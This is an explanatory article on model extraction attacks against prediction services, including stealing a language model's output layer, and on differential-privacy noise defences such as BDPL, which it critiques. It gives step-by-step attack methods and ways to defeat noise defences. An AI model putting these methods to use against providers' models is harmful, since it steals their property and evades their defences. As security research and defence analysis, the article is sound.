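# Model extraction attacks on prediction services, and why differential privacy noise often fails to stop them

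## Prediction services, regression models and differential privacy

Model extraction means using a machine-learning model's answers to recover the model or build a copy that behaves like it. The target is usually a model behind a prediction service, a public interface through which a company sells a model's predictions without revealing the model. For example, a lender sends in an applicant's age, income and debts and gets back a probability of default, while the formula that produces it stays on the company's servers. This formula is the target model. If it is simple, a customer who chooses the inputs with some care can work it out from the answers. To prevent this, researchers have proposed adding random noise to the answers, using methods from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect the people whose records make up a dataset. Whether this noise also protects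 the model is disputed.

Prediction services were an ordinary cloud product by the mid-2010s. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, BigML and PredictionIO. (An API is an interface through which one program queries another.) A user uploaded a dataset, the provider trained a model on it, and the model then answered queries over the web. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge other users. The minimum price per 1,000 queries was $0.50 on Google and between $0.10 and $5 on BigML, depending on the subscription. The arrangement has changed little since. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe providers that offer one interface for training models and another for predictions, typically with payment per query.

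How easily a model can be extracted depends heavily on what the service returns. Some services return a number, such as a price or, for classification, a confidence score, which is the probability that the model assigns to a class. Others return only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A label gives far less information, since messages with spam probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled "spam". Withholding confidence scores slows extraction but does not prevent it. Of the five services that Tramèr's team examined, only PredictionIO withheld them.

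### Two models and one transformation

Linear regression predicts a number with the formula f(x) = a·x + b. Here x is a list of n input values, a is a list of n weights, a·x is the sum of each input times its weight, and b is a constant called the intercept. The weights and the intercept are the model's n + 1 coefficients. Training means choosing the coefficients that minimize the average squared gap between predictions and recorded outcomes.

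The number n can be larger than the number of attributes in the original dataset, because a category such as the colour of a mushroom's cap has to be converted to numbers before it can enter the sum. The usual method gives each possible colour its own column of zeros and ones. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists 22 attributes for the Mushroom dataset, which is often used in this literature. Tramèr and colleagues recode categories in this way, and the dataset has 112 attributes in their experiments.

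Logistic regression handles yes-or-no questions. It computes the same kind of weighted sum and then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The weights w and the intercept β take the place of a and b, and the result is the probability of a "yes". A service that returns labels will return "yes" when this probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when w·x + β is positive. The inputs for which w·x + β = 0 form the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. This boundary is a straight line when inputs have two features and a plane when they have three.

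The squeezing hides very little. Write p for the probability that the service returns. Then 1/p = 1 + e^−(w·x + β), so (1 − p)/p = e^−(w·x + β), and taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

The left-hand side is the log-odds of p, and the right-hand side is linear in the weights and intercept. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the intercept is 0.5. A customer who sends the input (1, 1) gets back p ≈ 0.818, computes ln(0.818/0.182) ≈ 1.5, and now has a linear equation in the three unknowns: w₁ + w₂ + β = 1.5. With two more independent equations, the customer can solve for all three, and this is an equation-solving attack. Extracting a logistic regression from its confidence scores is therefore the same as extracting a linear regression, except that the attacker first converts each score to log-odds.

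The same amount of noise on a probability causes a larger error in the customer's equation when the probability is close to 0 or 1, because the equation uses log-odds. If the service shifts a probability from 0.5 to 0.505, the log-odds move by 0.02, but an equal shift from 0.99 to 0.995 moves them by 0.70. If noise pushes the probability above 1, the log-odds are undefined.

### What the extractor wants, and how to measure success

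The most obvious motive for extracting a model is money. A customer with a working copy stops paying for queries, so the provider can't recover its training costs through prediction fees as planned. Another motive is evasion. A spammer who knows the weights in a linear spam filter can see which words push a message over the spam threshold and leave them out.

Tramèr and colleagues also show that extracting a model can help an attacker recover its training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the input that the model most confidently matches to a given person. Through a prediction service, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr's team instead used 41,216 queries to extract the model, a many-class relative of logistic regression, and then ran the face search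 on their own copy without querying the service again. The pictures looked the same as those from the original model and took roughly a twentieth of the queries.

These purposes do not all require the same kind of copy. Someone who wants free labels needs a model that behaves like the target, but does not need the true coefficients. A copy can give all the right labels even if every coefficient is wrong. Doubling the weights and the intercept in the example above, to 4, −2 and 1, never changes the sign of w·x + β, so the doubled model gives every input the same label as the original. However, its probability for the input (1, 1) is 0.95, while the original's is 0.82.

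The most common measure of how closely a copied classifier matches its target is the extraction rate, the share of test inputs to which both models give the same label. Tramèr's team instead report the share on which the two disagree, which they call test error. They also report a stricter measure, uniform error, which is the rate of disagreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, including combinations that no real customer would send. In their experiments, 10,000 such inputs were enough for a stable figure. When they copied a small neural network with 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs but only 94.32% of uniformly drawn ones. Where scores matter as well as labels, one can compare the two models' probabilities directly. For linear regression, which has no class labels, Li and colleagues use the average squared difference between the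 copy's predictions and the target's.

An extraction rate measures a copy's agreement with the target model, not its accuracy, so correcting the target's errors lowers the rate. The baseline can also be higher than 50%. If a filter labels 90% of messages legitimate, a copy that labels every message legitimate scores 90% without having learned anything.

### Differential privacy

The problem that differential privacy addresses looks much like model extraction. In an example from *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), a company publishes the average salary of its 25 employees, $500,000. It then hires a 26th, Rick, and publishes the new average, $505,000. Anyone can now solve (25 × 500,000 + x)/26 = 505,000 for Rick's salary, x, which is $630,000. If the company had added random noise to each average, the equation would not have given Rick's exact salary.

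Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2006. Take a randomised procedure M that receives a dataset and produces an output; the field's word for it is a mechanism. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ in a single record. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

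ε is the privacy budget. When δ is zero and ε = 0.1, changing one record can make any output at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, the output can become up to 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 5, up to 148 times, which is a weak guarantee. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. δ is a small allowance for failure, and practitioners usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

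The inequality holds however much computing power or outside knowledge an attacker has, which largely explains why the method is well regarded. The US standards institute NIST now has an official guide to assessing differential privacy claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). But the inequality concerns a single training record, not the model's coefficients, so a separate argument is needed to show whether it protects them.

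Authors also differ over what it means for two datasets to differ by one record. Some call datasets neighbours when one has an extra record, while others call them neighbours when one record is replaced with another. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so a mechanism with budget ε under the first definition may have a budget as large as 2ε under the second.

The amount of noise needed for a given ε depends on the sensitivity of the released quantity, which is the most that one record can change it. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides, and sets the distribution's scale to sensitivity divided by ε. A statistic over many people, such as an average, needs little noise because one person can barely change it. For example, one person can change the average age of 10,000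 people aged between 0 and 100 by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 years. For ε = 0.5 the scale is therefore 0.02, and the published average lies within 0.06 years of the true average 95% of the time.

The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the bell curve instead, with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε

where Δ is the sensitivity. It needs a δ above zero. For the average age, with ε = 0.5 again and δ = 0.00001, σ comes to about 0.1 years, more than three times the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. The bell curve earns its keep when the release consists of many numbers at once. The Laplace mechanism measures sensitivity by adding up the changes in all of them, whereas the Gaussian mechanism uses the straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). If one record can shift each of 100 averages by 0.01, the sum of the changes is 1 but the distance is only 0.1. The standard proof of the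 formula covers values of ε up to 1; larger budgets need a refined version that Balle and Wang published in 2018.

Predictions are a harder case than averages, because the sensitivity of a prediction is the most that one training record could shift it by changing the trained model. Li and colleagues derive a sensitivity of √3 for linear and logistic regression on data rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measured on the log-odds in the logistic case. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula then gives a σ of about 8.4, compared with log-odds of 1.5 in the worked example.

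A service that returns a label can't add numerical noise to it, but can use randomised response, which returns the true label with a set probability above one half and the wrong label otherwise. The statistician Warner proposed the method in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a common version, the respondent tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second coin, so the answer is true three times in four. A "yes" doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it, but the survey can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes", the best estimate is that "yes" is true for 300 of the 1,000, since three quarters of 300 plus one quarter of the other 700 makes 400. In general, a truth probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) satisfies differential privacy with budget ε and δ = 0,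 which gives 73% at ε = 1.

Two rules apply to every differentially private mechanism. Under composition, the privacy budgets of successive answers add up, so 100 answers at ε = 0.5 use a total budget of 50. Under post-processing, no calculation on the released answers can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the private data.

### Where the noise goes

A provider can add noise during training, for instance to the objective function that the coefficients minimise. The privacy loss is then incurred once, and later predictions add nothing to it. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, treats a model trained this way as safe to publish, including its weights, as far as its training records are concerned. This guarantee does not protect the weights themselves, which the provider wants to keep secret.

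The provider can add noise to each prediction before returning it, without changing the model. The same guide ranks this as the option that loses the least accuracy, but only for a limited number of predictions. The limit is due to composition. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023) point out in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* that each prediction uses up more of the privacy budget, so the provider has to cap the number it gives out, which a business that charges by the query would presumably prefer not to do.

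Input noise can mean noise added to the training records or to a customer's query. Privacy researchers usually mean the training records, and *How to DP-fy ML* rates noise at that level as the hardest to get right. Li and colleagues instead add noise to the query before the model processes it, and then to the answer.

Researchers disagree on whether adding noise to a prediction service's answers keeps a regression model secret. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) describes how Zheng and colleagues concentrate the noise near the decision boundary to make outputs there indistinguishable from each other. Li and colleagues reply that noise with a fixed privacy budget fails because a customer can send the same query many times and average the answers. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020)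 maintain that noise protects the model if the service cuts the budget as its estimate of the leaked information rises. The remaining option is to give exact answers but limit access to them through query monitoring and access controls, which Zhao and colleagues list among a provider's defences.

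## Recovering coefficients from exact answers and from labels

In an equation-solving attack, each exact answer gives one linear equation in the model's coefficients. Recovering a model with d features takes d + 1 linearly independent equations.

To see when an equation is redundant, put a 1 in front of each input x. The answer (or its log-odds, for a logistic regression) is then the product of the extended input (1, x) and the list of coefficients (β, w). Stack d + 1 extended inputs as the rows of a square matrix X, and write θ for the coefficients and y for the answers:

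Xθ = y

If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the rows are linearly independent, so X has an inverse and θ = X⁻¹y is the only solution. Fewer queries are not enough, because for any d rows there is a list of numbers v, not all zero, whose product with every row is zero. A model with coefficients θ + v would give the same d answers as the target model, so the customer couldn't tell which coefficients were the target's.

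The extended inputs must be linearly independent. Tramèr and colleagues state this condition for the inputs themselves, which can't be right because d + 1 lists of d numbers are never linearly independent. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) state it correctly in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. For two features, the condition means that the three inputs must not lie on one line. If a customer sends (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the answers are β, β + w₁ + w₂ and β + 2w₁ + 2w₂. The first two answers imply the third, so the customer learns the sum of the weights but neither weight.

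This is easy to avoid. An input of all zeros returns the intercept, and an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns the intercept plus one weight. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous range also work, since they almost never produce redundant equations. The customer can choose all the inputs before seeing any answer and send them as one batch.

### A worked example

Take a logistic regression with two features and three unknown coefficients. The customer sends three inputs and converts each returned probability to log-odds, rounded here to whole numbers:

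| Input | Probability p | p/(1 − p) | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 | β = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 7.40 | 2 | β + w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | β + w₂ = 0 |

So β = 1 and w = (1, −1), and the customer can now compute every prediction the service sells. A fourth query can check the result. For the input (2, 1), the copy predicts log-odds of 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, or a probability of 0.881. If the service returns something else, the target isn't a logistic regression on these two features.

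Providers often rescale inputs before applying the model, but this doesn't prevent extraction. If the service subtracts an average m from a feature x and divides by a spread s, it computes w(x − m)/s + β, which equals (w/s)x + (β − wm/s) and is still linear in x. The customer can therefore recover the combined coefficients, w/s and β − wm/s, without knowing m or s.

### The experiments of 2016

Tramèr's team tried the attack on six datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Two were synthetic, with two features each, and the others were public datasets on diabetes (8 features), breast cancer (10), income (108) and mushrooms (112). They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the records in each dataset, then extracted it with exactly d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 for the mushrooms. Every copy gave the same label as its target on all the inputs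 they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹.

At Google's prices of the time, the largest of these extractions would have cost less than ten cents. The cost does not depend on the size of the training set, so a provider that spends more on data gets no extra protection from its query fees. Extracting the model trained on the income data, which had 48,842 records, took only 109 queries.

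Tramèr and colleagues also extracted models with more than two classes. A softmax regression has a separate list of weights and an intercept for each of its c classes, c(d + 1) coefficients in all, and returns c probabilities. The team treated the resulting equations as non-linear and solved them by numerical optimisation, using one query per coefficient. This took 260 queries on average, and 650 for Digits, a set of handwritten numerals with 64 features and ten classes. In exact arithmetic, only d + 1 queries are needed to determine everything that affects the predictions, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in the input, just as the log-odds are.

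Neural networks are harder to extract because no such transformation makes them linear. The team needed 11,125 queries, five per coefficient, to reach 99.96% agreement on test inputs for a small network with 2,225 coefficients.

One of their experiments recovered training data directly. A kernel logistic regression compares each input with stored training examples. These examples are part of the model's formula, so an attacker can treat them as additional unknowns. They built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits and solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns. Some of the recovered images recognisably matched those in the training set.

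They also attacked models on Amazon's live service. They uploaded public datasets to their own accounts, had Amazon train models on them, and then queried those models through the ordinary prediction interface. Extracting the ten-class Digits model took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. Extracting a yes-or-no model trained on the income data took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and fifteen cents. They spent nearly all of that time waiting for Amazon, which took about a tenth of a second to answer each query.

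The income model needed far more than 109 queries because Amazon's service, by default, sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave every bin its own coefficient. Ages 34 and 35, for example, might fall in the same bin and get the same score. The team therefore had to find the edges of the bins first. They varied one feature at a time, watched for changes in the score, and located each edge to within a thousandth. Recovering the coefficients was then easier because the service set the columns of any blank feature to zero, which let the team isolate a single coefficient by filling in only one feature.

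Amazon's documentation covered only part of this. The team guessed the missing details, extracted a model based on each guess, and compared its predictions with the service's. They could reuse the same answers to test every guess, so a wrong guess took computing time but no extra queries. The final copies matched their targets on every tested input.

### When the service returns only labels

Lowd and Meek had already shown in 2005, in work on evading spam filters and similar detectors, that the obvious defense of withholding scores doesn't protect a linear classifier. Their attack looks for points on the decision boundary, where w·x + β = 0. The customer knows the log-odds are zero there, so finding such a point is as good as getting a score.

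Finding such a point takes a line search. Return to the model with β = 1 and w = (1, −1), and suppose that the service now says only "yes" or "no". The input (0, 0) gets a "yes" and (0, 3) gets a "no", so the boundary crosses the line between them. The midpoint (0, 1.5) gets a "no", which puts the crossing below 1.5. The next midpoint, (0, 0.75), gets a "yes", which puts it above 0.75. Each query halves the gap, and after 20 of them the customer has located the crossing at (0, 1) to within about three millionths. A second search, from (1, 0) to (1, 3), ends at (1, 2). The two points give

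β + w₂ = 0
β + w₁ + 2w₂ = 0

and therefore w₂ = −β and w₁ = β. Since (0, 0) got a "yes", β is positive.

That took about 40 queries instead of three, and it leaves β itself unknown, because multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number never changes a label. The missing scale doesn't matter to a spammer, but it does to a lender who sets interest rates by the probability of default. A lender with some past loans of its own could estimate the scale from them, but the scale that best fits those loans may not be the target model's.

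Tramèr and colleagues ran the Lowd-Meek attack on their yes-or-no models and needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. Both figures are 50 times what equation solving took, or 50 queries per coefficient. They also tried a looser method called adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy on random inputs labelled by the service, has the service label new inputs where the copy is least certain, retrains, and repeats. The copy reached 99% agreement with the service after 827 queries on average. Adaptive retraining did better than Lowd and Meek's method with few queries and worse with many. It also works when the service itself recodes categories as numbers. A line search fails there because a customer can't send a colour halfway between red and green.

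Extracting a model from labels alone is harder when it has more classes. Softmax models took 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement, and Digits took 65,000. For neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test inputs. With that many queries, the team doubted that stealing the model would be cheaper than paying for its predictions.

The number of queries needed to extract a linear classifier has since fallen considerably. Chandrasekaran's team noticed that extraction from labels is the same problem as active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The closest match is query synthesis, where the learner can make up any input instead of picking from a pool of real ones. Any query synthesis algorithm is therefore also an extraction attack that needs the same number of queries.

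The team used one that tracks all the weight lists consistent with the labels so far and constructs each new query to rule out a large part of them. They tested it on halfspaces, which are linear classifiers that return only which side of the boundary an input falls on. These labels don't depend on the scale of the weights, so the team scaled the true and extracted weights to length 1 and measured the distance between them, called the geometric error. For a halfspace with 64 features, 900 queries reduced this error to 10⁻⁴ and would cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. The Lowd-Meek attack, at 50 queries per coefficient, would have needed over 3,000 queries, although the two teams measured precision differently.

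An attacker can't do much better than 900 queries, because a label carries at most one bit of information and fixing a direction in 64 dimensions to within 10⁻⁴ takes roughly 63 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 840 bits. Withholding scores thus multiplies the number of queries needed to extract a linear model by perhaps 14, from 65 to 900, which is still a trivial number. These figures assume that the service always returns the model's actual label. If it sometimes returns the wrong one, the attacker needs more queries.

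### Rounded scores

A service can also round its scores, which reveals less than full scores but more than labels alone. In 2016, BigML rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attack on softmax models with probabilities rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and although rounding to two or three weakened the attack, it still did far better than adaptive retraining from labels with the same number of queries. Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attack on them uses the exact score to recognise which branch an input has reached. Three or four decimals were enough to severely weaken that attack on most of the classification trees they tried.

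In the two-feature example, the three probabilities rounded to two decimals are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.50, and the equations give β = 0.99 and w = (1.00, −0.99). Rounded to one decimal, they are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, and the solution becomes β = 0.85 and w = (1.35, −0.85). Rounding, like noise, does more damage to scores close to 0 or 1, but the customer can usually choose inputs that keep the score near 0.5.

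A customer who can make more queries can undo even one-decimal rounding, because they know the exact probability at each point where the rounded score jumps. Along the inputs (t, 0), the rounded score goes from 0.7 to 0.8 where the true probability is 0.75, and from 0.8 to 0.9 where it is 0.85. The corresponding log-odds are 1.099 and 1.735. A line search finds the jumps at t = 0.099 and t = 0.735. The log-odds and t both rise by 0.636 between the jumps, so w₁ = 1, and subtracting 0.099 from 1.099 gives β = 1. Two searches of about 20 queries each therefore recover both numbers, including their scale. Labels alone don't determine the scale because a label is a score rounded to no decimals, which jumps only at 0.5.

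### The final layer of a language model

A language model's last step is a softmax regression whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token. The customer can't see the hidden state, so they can't write down the earlier equations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead relies on h being far smaller than the vocabulary. The logit vectors span only h dimensions, however many prompts the customer sends. Factorising a matrix of more than h of these vectors reveals h, and also W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

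With OpenAI's permission, they extracted this layer from two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The method doesn't work on earlier layers because they are non-linear. OpenAI returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but customers could add a bias to any token's logit to lift that token into the top five. Google and OpenAI then limited queries that combine the bias with returned probabilities, according to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). These limits raise the cost of the attack but don't rule it out.

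In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that recovering the output layer's remaining parameters would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They named OpenAI as the only major provider still returning probabilities, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini.

Hiding the probabilities may not stop extraction. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, recovered an approximate final layer from the order of the tokens alone, though a service can prevent this by returning only the top of the ranking. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted a small model's final layer, again up to an unknown matrix, using only the chosen token. They picked biases for which floating-point rounding depends on the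 size of the logit.

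## The case for adding noise near the decision boundary

Attacks that work from labels alone spend most of their queries near the decision boundary. In the line search from (0, 0) to (0, 3), 17 of the 20 queries land less than 0.125 from the crossing at (0, 1). Active learning also concentrates its queries near the boundary, because the most informative inputs are those whose labels the attacker can't predict. Honest customers have no reason to favour such inputs. A lender, for example, submits the details of whoever applies for a loan. A service that gave unreliable labels near the boundary and exact labels elsewhere would therefore expose an attacker to far more noise than an honest customer.

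Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) built a defence on this argument in *BDPL*, short for "boundary differentially private layer". The layer is a program that sits between a yes-or-no classifier and its customers. At the setting they used most, it flips 46.5% of the labels near the boundary. The chance that all 17 close queries in the line search get true answers is then about 1 in 41,000, and a single wrong answer sends the search into a stretch that doesn't contain the crossing.

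The search still ends between 0.75 and 1.125 because its first three answers were exact. BDPL blurs the boundary only over a narrow band, so the attacker can still find its rough position. Zheng's team claim only that the attacker can't locate the boundary more precisely than a margin the provider chooses.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also recommend noise that varies with the query. They show that flipping every label at the same rate, if the rate is below one half, only multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs. They describe an earlier design by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in which the provider learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. These classifiers disagree mostly near the boundary, so most of the noise falls there. On 15 datasets, the attacker's error was typically ten times as large as with a single fixed classifier, whether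 or not that classifier's labels had independent noise. When Chandrasekaran's team tested this defence, the best active learning algorithms failed to recover the model, but passive learning, which doesn't adapt its queries to earlier answers, succeeded.

### How the layer works

The provider chooses two numbers: Δ, which sets the width of the noisy band, and a privacy budget ε, which sets how often labels in the band are flipped. All features run from −1 to 1. BDPL handles a query in four steps:

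1. Look the query up. If the service has already given a randomised answer to exactly this input, return the same answer again.
2. Otherwise, compute the true label and the labels of the 2d corner points. Each corner point is the query with one of its d features raised or lowered by Δ.
3. If every corner point has the same label as the query, return the true label. If any of them differs, the query lies in the "boundary-sensitive zone", and the layer flips its label with a fixed probability.
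4. Store the randomised answer and return it.

With Δ = 1/8, the fourth query of the line search, (0, 0.9375), is in the zone. Its log-odds are 0.0625, so its true label is "yes", but raising the second feature by 1/8 gives (0, 1.0625), which has log-odds of −0.0625 and the label "no".

Zheng's team designed the corner test for models such as neural networks, whose boundary has no simple formula. Logistic regression allows a shortcut, because moving feature i by Δ changes the log-odds by Δ times the size of that feature's weight. A query is therefore in the zone when its log-odds are closer to zero than Δ times the largest weight. If the largest weight is 2 and Δ = 1/8, the zone covers probabilities between about 0.44 and 0.56.

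They prove that the test finds exactly the queries within Δ of the boundary if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and distance is Manhattan distance, the sum of the changes in all features. They also claim, wrongly, that the test has no false negatives under other measures of distance. In the example, the input (0, 1.15) is only 0.106 from the boundary in a straight line, but the test misses it because none of its corner points has a different label.

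The test takes little computation for a small model. The version of the Mushrooms data used in the paper has 113 attributes, so a query outside the zone takes 226 extra predictions, two per attribute. A query inside the zone can take fewer, because the test stops at the first corner where the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the query.

The layer stores its answers because the customer would learn more from a second, independent flip of the same label than from the first alone. Storage may not be enough against a customer who changes the input slightly each time.

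### The definition and the flipping probability

Where ordinary differential privacy compares two datasets, Zheng's team compare two queries in the zone. Write y₁ and y₂ for their true labels and A(y₁) and A(y₂) for the answers that the customer receives. The layer satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy if, for every pair of queries in the zone,

e^−ε ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

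The fraction in the middle is the odds that the two true labels match, given the answers. If ε is small, the odds stay close to even, and the customer can hardly tell whether the boundary runs between the two queries.

The flipping probability follows from this. Let p be the probability that the layer returns the true label, and suppose that both answers are "yes". The true labels match if both answers are true or both are false, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². They differ if exactly one answer is false, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the odds to the highest value allowed gives

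(p² + (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p)) = e^ε

The two probabilities add up to 1, so 2p(1 − p) = 1/(1 + e^ε). Solving for p and taking the root above one half,

p = ½ + ½ √((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))

This simplifies the expression in the paper. For ε = 0.01 the square root is 0.0707, so p = 0.535 and the layer flips the label with probability 0.465. The odds that two matching answers come from matching labels are 0.5025 to 0.4975, or 1.01 to 1, as the definition requires.

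The calculation assumes that the customer initially considers all four combinations of true labels equally likely. This is a poor assumption for two nearly identical queries, which almost certainly share a true label regardless of what the service answers.

A budget of 0.01 is less strict than it sounds, because the same flipping probability in ordinary randomised response, 46.5%, corresponds to a budget of ln(0.535/0.465) ≈ 0.14. An ordinary budget of 0.01 would mean flipping 49.75% of labels. The two scales differ because the boundary definition measures what a pair of answers reveals about whether two labels match. When each answer is only slightly more likely to be true than false, the pair reveals very little about that. For small budgets, a boundary budget of ε corresponds to an ordinary budget of about √(2ε). The first four rows below show budgets that Zheng's team tested, and the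 last shows one that their critics used.

| Boundary ε | Probability of a flipped label | Ordinary ε for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.465 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.450 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.400 | 0.41 |
| 0.64 | 0.222 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 1.66 |

### The experiments of 2019

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on the Mushrooms dataset, where the model predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous, and on Adult, a census dataset where it predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained two models on each dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The attacker sent up to 20,000 line-search queries and trained a copy of the same model type on the answers. In the main test, Δ was 1/8 and ε was 0.01.

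The layer made little difference to attacks with fewer than 5,000 queries. Against larger attacks, it lowered the extraction rate by up to 12% compared with no defence, and the drop was similar for both kinds of model. These rates cover only inputs inside the zone, where the copy does worst, so the drop over all inputs is presumably smaller.

The team measured utility to customers as the share of answers that the layer leaves unflipped. After 20,000 queries, utility was above 80% in every case except logistic regression on the Adult data. They attribute the exception to that model having few parameters, which they say forces the layer to flip more labels. But the probability of flipping an answer in the zone near the decision boundary was the same in every test, so more of that model's queries must have fallen in the zone.

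The same arithmetic can check the premise that honest queries are mostly far from the boundary. If the layer flips 46.5% of labels in the zone and 20% of all labels, then 43% of the queries are in the zone. At 90% utility, the share is still 22%. The premise therefore holds in most of these tests, but by a smaller margin than the argument implies.

Changing Δ, which sets the width of the zone, affected both extraction and utility more than changing the privacy budget ε. Widening the zone from Δ = 1/64 to 1/8 cut the extraction rate by up to 12% for logistic regression and 10% for the neural network. Lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 cut it by no more than 4%, even though this more than doubles the share of flipped labels. Utility fell by about 10% when Δ rose from 0.01 to 0.1, and by about 5% when ε fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

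The team tested whether the position of the noise matters by comparing BDPL with uniform flipping, which treats all queries alike. Using the logistic regression on Mushrooms, they raised the number of uniform flips until both defences gave the same overall extraction rate. The rate for inputs in the boundary zone was then 5–7% lower with BDPL, which they estimate means 30–50% more errors there.

This is good evidence that the layer puts the attacker's errors where it is meant to, but weaker evidence that BDPL protects the model better. The overall rates were equal by design, so the copy made under BDPL must have been more accurate outside the zone than the one made under uniform flipping. The team also don't report how many flips the uniform defence needed, so it is unclear which defence gives honest customers more wrong answers for the same protection.

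### "No matter how many queries"

Zheng's team claim that the attacker can't find the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries are issued". They base this on the definition and on the extraction curves, most of which flatten before 5,000 queries and the slowest at 15,000 or 20,000. They conclude that BDPL sets a theoretical upper bound on the extraction rate.

The definition does not support this, because it limits only what two answers reveal about two labels, not what thousands of answers reveal together. The curves do show that the line-search attack, followed by ordinary training on the noisy labels, was gaining little from further queries by 20,000. But the experiment stops there, so the curves can't show whether more queries would help.

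The experiments can't distinguish a ceiling from a 200-fold delay, because slow progress would also make the curve look flat. In the formula of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the flipping probability. This factor is about 200 when ρ = 0.465, so another 5,000 queries in the zone provide about as much information as 25 exact labels. With over a hundred coefficients to estimate, 25 labels would barely change the curve.

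An attacker can also get around the noise when the model is linear, because the zone has sharp edges and the boundary runs exactly down its middle. In the example, the customer could send 400 different inputs from (0, 0.8) to (0, 1.2), in steps of 0.001. The answers would be all "yes" up to 0.875, a mixture from there to 1.125, and all "no" after that. The first "no" and the last "yes" mark the two edges to within a few thousandths, and the crossing, at 1, is halfway between them. No input repeats, so the service never reuses a stored answer. Flipping exactly half the labels in the zone wouldn't help either, since the mixture would begin and end in the same places.

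### The journal version

Zheng, Ye and colleagues extended the method in two ways in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (online 2020, print 2022). The first covers models with more than two classes. The layer samples corner points whose label differs from the query's, takes the most common label among them as the "counter class", and randomises between this and the true label.

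The second version has no zone and removes the sharp edges by adding some noise to every query. The privacy budget grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary and equals ε at distance Δ. The layer estimates the distance by repeating the corner test with larger or smaller steps. With the team's main settings, Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, the flipping probability is 50% on the boundary, 36% at distance Δ and still 12% at a distance of 1. The scan for edges no longer works, but customers far from the boundary now get wrong labels too, and the original appeal of the method was that it spared them.

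The version without a zone protected better in all four tests, lowering the extraction rate for logistic regression by about a further 4%. Here ε matters more than Δ. Cutting ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered the extraction rate for logistic regression by up to 25%, while utility changed by 35%.

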